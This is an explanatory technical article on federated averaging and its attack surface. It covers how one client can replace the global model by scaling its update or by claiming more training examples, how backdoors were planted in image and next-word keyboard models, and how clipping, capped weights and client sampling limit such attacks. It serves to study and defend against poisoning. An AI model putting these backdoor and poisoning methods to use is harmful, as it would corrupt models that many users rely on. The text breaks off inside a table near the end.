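# Federated averaging and its attack surface: clients, sampling and aggregation, with the case of federated recommendation

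## How federated averaging works and who takes part

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside many separate organisations. The participants are called clients. A central server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it a little further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server merges the results. The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016 and which is named after its merging step, a weighted average. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, reports that by 2019 Google was using federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple was using it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri".

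Federated averaging is attractive because participants do not have to hand over their data. However, the finished model depends on training that the server's owner does not see, on machines the owner does not control.

### The problem and the objective

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016, formally published in 2017). They began with the problem of training models on data from phones. The best training data for a keyboard is what people type on it, since public substitutes such as Wikipedia read quite differently from chat. This text also needs no manual labelling, because the next word a user types is the right answer for a model that predicts next words. But it includes passwords and private messages, so uploading it is a bad idea.

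Training on data that stays on users' phones is awkward. Each phone's data reflects one person's habits, so it does not resemble the population's. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Heavy users hold far more examples than light ones, and there may be more clients than there are examples on a typical client. Phones also upload slowly (McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 MB per second or less) and take part only when they are charging and on free wi-fi. But a phone can process its small dataset quickly, so federated averaging has each client do more computing between messages to reduce the number of messages that training needs.

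Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss, or prediction error, of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s examples. The aim is to find

$$\min_w f(w), \qquad f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

This is the ordinary average loss over all the examples, grouped by client. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, each $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation. With non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$.

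### One round

At the start of round $t$, the server holds the global model $w_t$. It picks a random cohort $S_t$ of $m = CK$ of the $K$ clients, where $C$ is the client fraction. Each client in the cohort downloads $w_t$, splits its data into batches of $B$ examples, and takes one gradient step per batch. Each step is a small move, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. After $E$ passes through its data, the client uploads the resulting model. The server then averages the uploaded models.

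```
Server:
  initialise w_0
  for each round t = 0, 1, 2, ...
      m   = max(C*K, 1)
      S_t = random set of m clients
      for each client k in S_t, in parallel
          w_k = ClientUpdate(k, w_t)
      N_t = sum of n_k over the clients in S_t
      w_{t+1} = sum over k in S_t of (n_k / N_t) * w_k

ClientUpdate(k, w):
  split client k's data into batches of size B
  repeat E times
      for each batch b
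          w = w - eta * gradient of loss(w; b)
  return w
```

The weights $n_k/N_t$ add up to one, so the averaging line can also be written in terms of updates. If $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$ is the change client $k$ made, then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k .$$

The fraction $n_k/N_t$ is the client's aggregation weight, and it applies to a hostile client's update just as it does to anyone else's.

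Setting $B=\infty$, so that the whole local dataset forms one batch, and $E=1$ gives a simpler algorithm that McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD. Each client now takes a single step, $w_k = w_t-\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of $F_k$ at $w_t$. The average of these models is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{N_t}\,g_k,$$

which is one gradient step on the cohort's pooled data. FedSGD therefore behaves like ordinary distributed training, at a price of one round of communication per step. FedAvg lets client $k$ take about $E n_k/B$ steps before it reports.

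With this change, averaging could produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues got one when they trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits from different random starting points and averaged their parameters. When both networks started from the same point, the averaged model had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg always uses a shared starting point because every member of the cohort begins from $w_t$.

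### A round worked by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which predicts the length of a text message in words. The loss is half the mean squared error, so a client's gradient is $w$ minus the average length of its messages. Let $w_t=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, and suppose each client makes $E=2$ passes over its data, treating it as one batch. Each pass then moves $w$ halfway to the client's average.

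| Client | Messages | Average length | Weight | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 0.1 | 12 | 13 | +3 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 0.3 | 14 | 16 | +6 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 0.6 | 11 | 11.5 | +1.5 |

The server computes $0.1\times13+0.3\times16+0.6\times11.5=13.0$. The best value for the 100 messages together is 14.0. FedSGD would have averaged after the first pass, giving $0.1\times12+0.3\times14+0.6\times11=12.0$, and would have needed a second round to reach 13.0. Two local passes match two FedSGD rounds exactly only because this toy loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a neural network, each extra pass also moves the clients' models away from each other as each fits its own data more closely.

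*Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the same paper, gives the averaging line as a sum over all $K$ clients with weights $n_k/n$. This is incorrect because clients outside the cohort have not trained in that round. A footnote in the 2023 revision corrects the error, and the pseudocode above follows the correction.

Other researchers had meanwhile built on the old line. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) took it to mean that absent clients keep the old model $w_t$. If the three clients above belong to a federation with 1,000 messages in total, that interpretation gives $0.9\times10+0.1\times13=10.3$, while the corrected rule gives 13.0. Anyone comparing results across papers, including attack results, has to check which version the code implements.

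### The experiments, and why C = 0.1

Most of the original experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. McMahan and colleagues gave 100 simulated clients 600 training images each. In the IID version they shuffled the images first. In the non-IID version they sorted them by digit and dealt each client two blocks of 300, so that most clients saw only two different digits. They then counted the rounds needed to reach 97% test accuracy with a small fully connected network, and 99% with a larger convolutional one. With batches of 10, the counts were:

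| Clients per round | Small network, IID | Small network, non-IID | Convolutional, IID | Convolutional, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 3275 | 50 | 956 |
| 10 | 87 | 664 | 18 | 206 |
| 20 | 77 | 619 | 18 | 200 |
| 50 | 75 | 443 | 18 | 261 |
| 100 | 70 | 380 | 16 | 97 |

Increasing the number of clients per round from one to ten cuts the number of rounds by a factor of roughly three to five. Increasing it from ten to a hundred helps much less, and for the small network on non-IID data it raises the total number of local training runs from 6,640 to 38,000. McMahan and colleagues therefore fixed $C=0.1$ for most of their remaining experiments, and many later simulations use the same value. They chose it from results with 100 simulated clients and two small networks, so there is no particular reason to prefer it for a federation of millions.

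Having each client do more local work reduced communication far more than adding clients did. On shuffled MNIST, the convolutional network needed 626 rounds with FedSGD and 18 with FedAvg at $E=20$, $B=10$. On the two-digit split the gain was smaller: FedSGD needed 483 rounds and FedAvg 173 at the same setting. Another FedAvg setting ($E=5$ with full batches) took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as FedSGD. The gain was larger in the most realistic test, in which McMahan and colleagues treated each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays as a client and trained a model to predict the next character. FedAvg needed 41 rounds and FedSGD 3,906. They suspected that the few very large roles helped, since those clients had enough text to make long local training worthwhile. In a larger trial, the clients were over 500,000 people who had posted on a social network, with 200 taking part per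 round. FedAvg needed 35 rounds and FedSGD 820.

On the Shakespeare task, very long local training could stall or even reverse progress. Li and colleagues later explained part of this for strongly convex losses, a class that excludes those of neural networks. They proved that FedAvg converges on non-IID data under two schemes for sampling and averaging, provided that the learning rate shrinks over time. They also constructed a case with a fixed rate and $E>1$ in which FedAvg settles away from the best model, at a distance that grows with the number of local steps. Honest updates differ from one another even when nobody is attacking, which also matters for security.

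### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues divide federations into two broad kinds. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other personal devices, up to about ten billion of them. The server cannot address a particular client, and each client will probably take part at most once in training a given model. A cross-silo federation joins between two and about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which have known identities and typically take part in every round. A single hostile client could have an enormous effect in a federation of hospitals, though it may be insignificant among phones.

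*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), written by Google engineers, describes the cross-device case in detail. Phones check in when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server picks a few hundred, sends each the model and a training program, and waits for reports. If too few arrive in time, it abandons the round. Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out on average, so the server selects 130% of the target number. One Gboard model for next-word prediction, with about 1.4 million parameters, was trained in 3,000 rounds over five days on data from 1.5 million users. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, which puts the client fraction in practice at 0.005 or less, far below 0.1.

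### Who sees and changes what

A compromised client is one that an attacker controls to some degree. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who can only feed a device false data from one who has broken into its software. The table combines this distinction with the access that Avent and colleagues and a recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), assign to each party.

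| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Every client's update, unless secure aggregation hides all but the sum; no raw data | The choice of clients, the training program, the averaging, the global model |
| Honest client | Its own data; the global model in rounds it joins | Its own update, by running the prescribed program on its real data |
| Compromised client, data only | The local data; not the model in training | Its examples and labels, and through them its update |
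| Compromised client, software too | The local data; the global model in rounds it joins | The local loss, learning rate, $E$ and $B$, the example count it reports, or the update itself |

No client sees another client's data or update unless the two collude. An attacker also cannot learn much about the model in training by querying the one already on the phone, because in production these are separate models, and engineers release the new one only after testing it. The server is the most powerful participant, and a dishonest server could easily carry out any of the attacks below. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that their method still requires some trust in the server. The attacks that follow assume an honest server and dishonest clients.

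In data poisoning, the attacker controls only the data. They might relabel every 3 as a 6 and leave the normal software to compute an update from the false examples. Model poisoning needs control of the software, and lets the attacker write the update directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient in either input is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can send a gradient of 50, which the normal software could not produce from any data. Since poisoned data acts only through the update it produces, a defence that held against all model poisoning would stop data poisoning too. Breaking into phones is much harder than feeding them bad data, so model poisoners will probably control fewer phones.

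Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a service whose model should reach 85% might settle for 80% without learning that anything was wrong. A backdoor preserves general accuracy and changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The trigger can be a small mark that the attacker adds to a picture, or a feature that pictures already have, such as the car's colour. With an existing feature, nobody has to alter the input. The two types can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every input amounts to an untargeted attack.

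McMahan and colleagues wrote that federated learning can reduce privacy and security risks by "limiting the attack surface to only the device", whereas central storage exposes both the device and the cloud. They also listed "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work. The two statements are compatible if the first is about data theft. An intruder at the data centre finds no store of messages to steal, although updates can still reveal some information, as they noted for models with sparse word features. The attack surface is larger for someone who wants to change the model, because every phone that may join a round can send updates that alter it.

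Bonawitz and colleagues describe how Google's production system uses Android's remote attestation to check that the phone and the app are genuine. This gives some protection against compromised devices, but none against an attacker who pays the owners of many genuine phones to type particular text. The paper mentions this case but leaves it unsolved.

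## How far one client can move the average

FedAvg's weighted average is linear in the updates, so a client that doubles the length of its update moves the model twice as far. FedAvg sets no limit on that length.

Write $p_k=n_k/N_t$ for client $k$'s weight. Suppose an attacker controls client $a$ and wants the next global model to be some model $X$. They need

$$w_t+p_a\Delta_a+\sum_{k\neq a}p_k\Delta_k=X,$$

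and $\Delta_a$ is the only term they choose. Solving for it gives

$$\Delta_a=\frac{1}{p_a}\Big(X-w_t-\sum_{k\neq a}p_k\Delta_k\Big).$$

This works for any $X$, so one client can dictate the outcome of the round. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved this, for clusters of machines that share a training job, for every rule that adds up its inputs with fixed non-zero weights. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. Choosing different weights does not help unless the server knows which client should get a weight of zero.

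In the text-message example of the previous section, client 1 has a weight of 0.1, and the other two clients together add 2.7 to the model's starting value of 10. To make the model predict 50 words, client 1 sends an update of $(50-10-2.7)/0.1=373$ instead of its honest +3.

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows what everyone else is sending, which a client in a federation normally does not. In this example, the attack loses little accuracy without that knowledge. If client 1 ignores the others and sends 400, the model ends up at 52.7, which is 2.7 above the target. That error is exactly what the honest clients contributed, so the attack is accurate whenever their contributions have a small sum.

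### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, argued that this happens as training nears its end. By then the global model has learned what the clients have in common, and each honest update mostly reflects the quirks of one client's data. These quirks point in different directions and largely cancel. The attacker can drop the unknown sum and send

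$$\Delta_a\approx\frac{1}{p_a}(X-w_t).$$

In this attack, called model replacement, the attacker starts from $w_t$, trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, and multiplies the difference $X - w_t$ by the inverse of the client's weight.

With 100 equal clients in the cohort, the weight is 0.01 and the factor is 100. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average update of the 99 honest clients, the server computes

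$$w_{t+1}=w_t+0.01\times100\,(X-w_t)+0.99\,\bar\Delta=X+0.99\,\bar\Delta .$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus roughly one ordinary round of honest training. Without the scaling, the same client would have moved the model 1% of the way to $X$.

An attacker may not know the right factor, because it depends on the other clients' weights and on any server learning rate, a number by which some servers multiply the average before applying it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor from round to round and checking how well the backdoor works. The factor need not be exact. In their next-word experiments, factors well below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 did not ruin the model.

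Honest updates cancel only approximately. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the assumption that they cancel failed in their experiments, and they tuned the factor to between 1 and the number of clients. They needed a larger factor when the clients' data were more alike.

### The image and next-word experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs unevenly among 100 clients. Each round, the server picked 10 clients and moved the model only a tenth of the way to their average, so each update had an effective weight of 1/100 and the attacker's factor was again 100.

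The attacker wanted the model to label three kinds of car as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of striped walls. CIFAR-10 has 30, 21 and 12 such photographs, respectively, and only the attacker had any of them. The compromised client mixed 20 into each batch of 64 and trained with a lower learning rate than the honest clients, which kept $X$ close to $w_t$. The test was narrow, since its 1,000 images were rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs per backdoor.

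One compromised client in one round immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. In a second set of runs, the attacker attacked every time the server picked one of their clients. An attacker who controlled 1% of the clients then did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data.

The next-word model was larger, with 10 million parameters, and the setting was closer to a phone keyboard. Each of 83,293 Reddit users was a client, with 247 posts on average, and 100 took part per round. The attacker chose the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the next word the model should suggest, "delicious". Controlling 0.01% of the clients, about eight people, was enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Such models predict ordinary words correctly at most about 20% of the time. Data poisoning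 would need far more clients than scaling to do as well, though the paper gives two figures: 400 in the introduction, and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,100, in the results. A single scaled update could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with at least 90% accuracy, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point.

Unscaled poisoning failed in the single-round test because averaging diluted it and later honest training erased what was left. An attacker who relied on it had to take part often and still made slow progress. Scaled backdoors also faded, and they faded faster when inserted early in training, because honest updates are then large and agree with one another, so they overwrite the backdoor. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel out, which is also when the replacement formula is most accurate. Backdoors lasted especially well in the next-word model,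 where word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, make up 94% of the parameters and each client changes only the embeddings for words in its own text.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, repeated model replacement on a Reddit next-word model and a tweet sentiment classifier. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and still did 200 rounds after the attack ended. The attacker was much stronger, though, with control of 10% of all clients and 200 rounds to use them.

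### Claiming more examples

The factor an attacker needs is the inverse of their weight, and in FedAvg the weight depends on a number that the client reports. The server cannot count examples it never sees. Take 99 honest clients with 600 examples each, 59,400 in total, and one compromised client that is free to claim any number:

| Examples claimed | Weight | Factor needed to replace the model |
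|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 100 |
| 6,600 | 10% | 10 |
| 59,400 | 50% | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.4% | 1.006 |

With the largest claim, the attacker can upload $X$ almost unchanged. The update no longer has to be unusually long, so a server that checks only length would not flag it.

Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested the claim of ten million examples on the Shakespeare task and on handwritten digits. In one attack, the client returned the current model with the sign of every parameter reversed. Performance quickly degraded under plain averaging. It also degraded when the server took a weighted median of the clients' values for each parameter, which is meant to resist extreme inputs, because a client with more than half the weight determines the weighted median by itself.

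One remedy is to cap the example count at $U$, so that a client claiming more than $U$ examples gets the weight of a client with $U$. The server picks the largest cap at which the biggest 10% of clients would hold no more than half the total weight. Without an attack, models trained with the cap did about as well as models trained with the full counts. Ignoring the counts lowered accuracy, particularly when the server aggregated with the median.

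This cap is much too high for a server that averages updates. In the example above, the cap is 48,600 examples, which leaves the attacker with 45% of the weight. A weighted median can tolerate an attacker with a minority of the weight, but an attacker facing an average only has to scale its update by 2.2. An averaging server needs a cap close to the number of examples an ordinary client holds. A cap of 1,000 would reduce the attacker's weight to 1.7%.

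Equal weights are simpler still. Dao and colleagues use them throughout their benchmark, and Wu and colleagues use them too, in both cases to stop clients from exaggerating how much data they hold. But equal weights change the objective. The server now minimises the average loss per client, so a message from a heavy user counts for less than one from a light user.

Neither remedy catches a client that has very little data and claims a normal amount. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a test with 20 clients in which each honest client had 2,500 images and each attacker had 100 but claimed to have as many as the others. The attackers trained normally on their images and lied only about the count. When eight of the clients were attackers, they held under 3% of the data but had 40% of the weight. Accuracy fell by about 20% even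 though the server was filtering out unusual updates, while two standard attacks reduced it by 2% to 5% under the same filters.

A server could also stop relying on reported counts and learn the weights during training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested this with 200 clients, 40% of which sent misdirected updates and understated their losses to look useful. Their average weight still fell from 0.005 to almost zero within about 30 rounds. The experiment used a three-layer network on handwritten digits, so it is early evidence.

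### Norm clipping

Limiting the weight is not enough by itself, since a client with 1% of the weight can still multiply its update by 100. The usual reply is to limit the update too. In norm clipping, the server measures each update's length $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks any update longer than a bound $S$:

$$\tilde\Delta_k=\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right).$$

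The update keeps its direction. Client $a$ now contributes $p_a\tilde\Delta_a$ to the new model, which has length at most $p_aS$, or $S/100$ with 100 equally weighted clients. Replacing the client's honest update with a malicious one can change the model by at most $2p_aS$, because the two updates could both have length $S$ and point in opposite directions.

Both limits matter, because clipping alone still lets the client that claims 59,400 examples move the model by up to $S/2$ if it keeps half the weight. With both in place, an attacker can fully replace the model in one round only if the replacement $X$ is within $p_aS$ of the current model $w_t$, so it has to find a backdoor very close to $w_t$.

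Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested whether attackers can backdoor a federated model. They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with about 100 digits each and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify the 7s of 30 particular writers as 1s. Unlike in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the kind the attacker targeted.

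Sun and colleagues compared two schedules for when compromised clients took part. In the fixed schedule, one compromised client appeared at regular intervals, which meant every round if the attacker controlled 3.3% of clients and every tenth round at 0.33%. In the random schedule, the server chose clients at random, so some rounds had several compromised clients and others had none. The results were similar, but the fixed schedule was slightly better for the attacker, and Sun and colleagues used it for the remaining tests. Even with no defence, the attack weakened as the compromised share fell below 1%.

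In the clipping tests, the attacker knows the clipping bound $S$. While training its backdoored model, the compromised client repeatedly pulls it back to within $S/30$ of $w_t$. It then scales the difference up by 30, so the server has nothing to clip. With an attacker in every round, a bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on normal accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound seldom affected them.

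A bound of 5 was too loose. Sun and colleagues then added a little random noise to each parameter, which weakened the backdoor further without hurting the model much. They call the combination "weak" differential privacy because the noise is far less than a real privacy guarantee would normally need. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives 0.025 as its variance, while the plot gives 0.025 as its standard deviation, which would mean about a sixth as much noise.

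Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective on their next-word model. With 1,000 clients per round, the backdoor remained effective if 50 of them were compromised and each scaled its update to just fit under the bound. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its normal task. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. Fifty colluding clients in a cohort of 1,000 have 5% of the weight, against 3.3% for Sun and colleagues' single client, and the tasks and models were different. A bound that works for one network is a poor guide to the right bound for another, so operators have to find it by measuring honest updates. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot measure individual updates, and clients would have to prove that they had clipped theirs.

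### An attacker who returns

The bound $p_aS$ applies to one round. An attacker who takes part in $R$ rounds can contribute up to $Rp_aS$ in total, so one of 100 equal clients can contribute up to $S$ after 100 rounds. Updates from honest clients counteract this in the meantime, but only if their data conflict with the backdoor, which is less likely when the backdoor concerns rare inputs. Sun and colleagues noted that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better than the one they studied, and left the question open.

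Dao and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an attacker who controlled 10% of clients. In one test, all of these clients sent scaled updates in a single round. In the others, they poisoned the model whenever the server happened to pick them during a window of 300 rounds. The table gives the percentage of trigger inputs on which the backdoor worked, averaged over 30 rounds, for photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten characters.

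| Attack | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled, fixed mark | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| 300 rounds, fixed mark | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| 300 rounds, unusual images | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| 300 rounds, mark optimised by the attacker | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| 300 rounds, mark split among clients | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

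Clipping stops the scaled attack almost completely but does very little against most of the slower attacks. A client that trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data produces an update of fairly normal length, so clipping hardly changes it, although the attacker needs more rounds. However, ten per cent is a large share of clients to control, and these results do not show that a handful of phones among millions could do the same.

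A sensible bound can still leave attackers considerable room in a small federation, as a test from October 2026 shows. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) trained a network intrusion detector across ten simulated oilfield sites. Their servers computed a reference update on a small clean dataset and rejected any update that was more than 3.5 times as long or pointed too far away from it. In the calibration rounds, the median honest update was 1.22 times the reference length and the longest was 2.07 times, so the limit left a margin for unusual but honest sites. If three of the ten sites are compromised and the servers accept every update, the attackers can together shift the average by $3\times3.5/10=1.05$ reference lengths, which is almost the length of a typical honest site's update. Aljumaily and colleagues found that backdoors passed the filter.

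The split mark in the last row of the table comes from an attack in which each compromised client trains on one piece of the mark that triggers the backdoor. Several papers had reported that splitting the mark makes a backdoor stronger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, pointed out that the original comparison was between several attackers with pieces and one attacker with the whole mark, and that later studies had not separated the effect of splitting from the effect of adding attackers. In 875 paired training runs, they found that adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the mark among the same number of attackers mattered much less once both versions were tuned equally, and whether it helped depended on where the pieces went. The extra attacks did not have to come from different clients. In a test with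 scaled updates, one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the success rate of four clients.

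## How client sampling sets an attacker's chances

An attacker can influence the model only in rounds that include one of their clients. In a federation of hospitals that usually means every round, but a server that draws 50 phones from millions will rarely draw one of the attacker's. How often the server draws an attacker's client depends on the share $\alpha$ of clients the attacker controls and on the cohort size $m$.

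### Counting compromised clients in a cohort

Suppose the attacker controls $A=\alpha K$ of the $K$ clients, and the server draws $m$ different clients, each with the same chance. The number $X$ of compromised clients in the cohort then has a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of aces in a hand of cards:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{A}{x}\binom{K-A}{m-x}}{\binom{K}{m}}.$$

The numerator counts the cohorts with exactly $x$ compromised clients, and the denominator counts all possible cohorts. The average of $X$ is $\alpha m$. If the cohort is a small part of the federation, each draw hardly changes the odds for the next, and the simpler binomial distribution is close enough:

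$$P(X=x)\approx\binom{m}{x}\alpha^x(1-\alpha)^{m-x}.$$

Some attacks need only one client in the cohort. The chance of that in a given round is

$$P(X\ge1)=1-\frac{\binom{K-A}{m}}{\binom{K}{m}}\approx1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

Other attacks have to get past a defence that works as long as the cohort contains no more than $q$ compromised clients. For these, the relevant chance is

$$P(X>q)=\sum_{x=q+1}^{m}P(X=x).$$

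If the server draws a fresh cohort each round and either event has probability $p$ in one round, the probability that it happens at least once in $T$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^T$.

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 clients, five of them compromised, and 20 drawn per round. The cohort includes at least one attacker in 68% of rounds. The paper's printed formula has the wrong denominator, but the 68% is right. The binomial approximation gives 64%, which is a little low because the server draws a fifth of the clients each round. In federations of phones, where the server draws a much smaller fraction, the exact and binomial formulas give practically the same answer.

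### A rare attacker over many rounds

If $\alpha=0.01\%$, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones, and $m=50$, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is $1-0.9999^{50}\approx 0.5\%$, or about one round in 200.

One of their simulations has about these proportions, with 34,000 clients, 50 per round and 500 rounds. Since 0.01% of 34,000 is 3.4, the attacker has three or four clients. With three, the attacker gets into one round in 227, and with four, one in 170. The approximate formula gives a 92% chance that the attacker takes part at least once in the 500 rounds, and an average of 2.5 appearances. Random sampling therefore limits this attacker to a few attempts at times they cannot choose, but does not keep them out.

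Timing matters because backdoors fade with later honest training. If a backdoor disappears within 50 rounds, the attacker needs one of their clients to be sampled in the last 50 rounds before release, which has a 22% chance. If it lasts 200 rounds, as some did in tests by Dao and colleagues, the chance is 63%. An attacker who plans to strike late in training, when model replacement is most accurate, also needs the luck of having a client sampled then.

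Real training runs can be longer and use bigger cohorts. A run of 3,000 rounds with 300 phones per round makes 900,000 draws, and at $\alpha=0.01\%$ about 90 of those draws would select a compromised phone.

### A common attacker and an unlucky cohort

When an attacker controls a tenth of the clients, nearly every cohort of reasonable size includes some of them, and an unlucky draw may include more than the defence can handle. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *FedVal* that a defence must tolerate far more attackers than the average round contains. In their example, 10% of clients are compromised, the server draws 30 clients per round, and the defence works when up to 40% of those drawn are compromised. They conclude that an attack is "very likely" to have succeeded after 25,000 rounds.

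Their calculation does not match the example. The text adds up the probabilities of nine or more compromised clients, but nine is only 30% of the cohort. The printed formula starts the sum at zero, which always gives 1. The binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Compromised clients among 30 | Chance per round | Average wait in rounds | Chance within 25,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 0.20% | 495 | almost 100% |
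| 12 or more | 0.0015% | 65,000 | 32% |
| 13 or more | 0.00023% | 434,000 | 5.6% |
| 14 or more | 0.00003% | 3.3 million | 0.8% |

Twelve compromised clients are exactly 40% of a 30-client cohort. If the defence fails at 40%, it fails in about 1.5 rounds per 100,000, and the chance of at least one such round in 25,000 is 32%. If it fails only above 40%, the attacker needs 13 clients in the cohort and the chance drops to 5.6%. Either way, the attacker is more likely to fail than succeed, but a defence would have to tolerate 13 compromised clients, when the average cohort here has three, to bring the risk over the whole run below 1%.

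These figures assume a very large federation. If 100 of 1,000 clients are compromised, the 32% falls to 22% under the hypergeometric formula. If ten of 100 clients are compromised, a cohort can never contain 12 compromised clients.

### When cohort size matters

If one unclipped update is enough to take over the model, larger cohorts help the attacker, because the chance of sampling at least one malicious client, $1-(1-\alpha)^m$, grows with the cohort size $m$. Each update has a smaller weight in a larger cohort's average, but without clipping the attacker can freely raise the scaling factor to make up for it.

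Clipping changes this. With equal weights and a clipping bound of $S$, one client contributes at most $S/m$ to the new model, and $X$ compromised clients contribute at most $XS/m$ together. Since $X$ averages $\alpha m$, the average limit per round is

$$\frac{\alpha m\,S}{m}=\alpha S,$$

whatever the cohort size. For $\alpha=0.01\%$:

| Clients per round | Rounds with a compromised client | Most that one client can contribute | Average limit per round |
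|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.02 S | 0.0001 S |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.002 S | 0.0001 S |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.0002 S | 0.0001 S |

With a bigger cohort, the attacker pushes the model more often but less each time. Over 500 rounds the pushes add up to at most 0.05 $S$ on average, a twentieth of the length of one clipped update. An attacker with one of 100 equal clients in every round could contribute 5 $S$ over the same period, 100 times as much. The average doesn't show whether rare large pushes do more damage than frequent small ones, because that depends on how quickly honest training undoes each.

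For a defence that tolerates a fixed fraction of attackers, larger cohorts are safer because the share of compromised clients varies less from round to round. With $\alpha=10\%$ and a cohort of ten, four or more clients are compromised in about one round in 78. With a cohort of 30, at least 40% are compromised in about one round in 65,000.

### Two tests of cohort size

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round with 1% of all clients compromised. This number had no noticeable effect on most of the attacks, including all those against clipping and against two rules that filter out unusual values or updates. The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging, which did more damage when each round included more clients. This fits the calculation above, because their attacker against plain averaging multiplies an update by a huge constant such as $10^{20}$, so the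 first compromised client the server picks ruins the model.

Each attack's score is the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so cohort size affects the score mainly by changing how long the model trains before an attacker is first sampled. With 1% of clients compromised, that takes about ten rounds on average with cohorts of ten, and two or three with cohorts of 50. A model that did well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would score almost as well as one that nobody attacked. The measure is fair for an operator who saves each version and can go back to the best one, but it would mislead anyone who deploys the last version.

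The results of Gabrielli and colleagues appear to differ. Accuracy rose with the number of clients drawn when they tested their defence, FLANDERS, on handwritten digits with ten clients, two of them compromised. FLANDERS predicts each client's next model from earlier rounds and discards the models furthest from their predictions. The table also shows how many models FLANDERS keeps under the paper's formula and how often the clients drawn include an attacker.

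| Clients drawn | Models kept | Rounds with a compromised client | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
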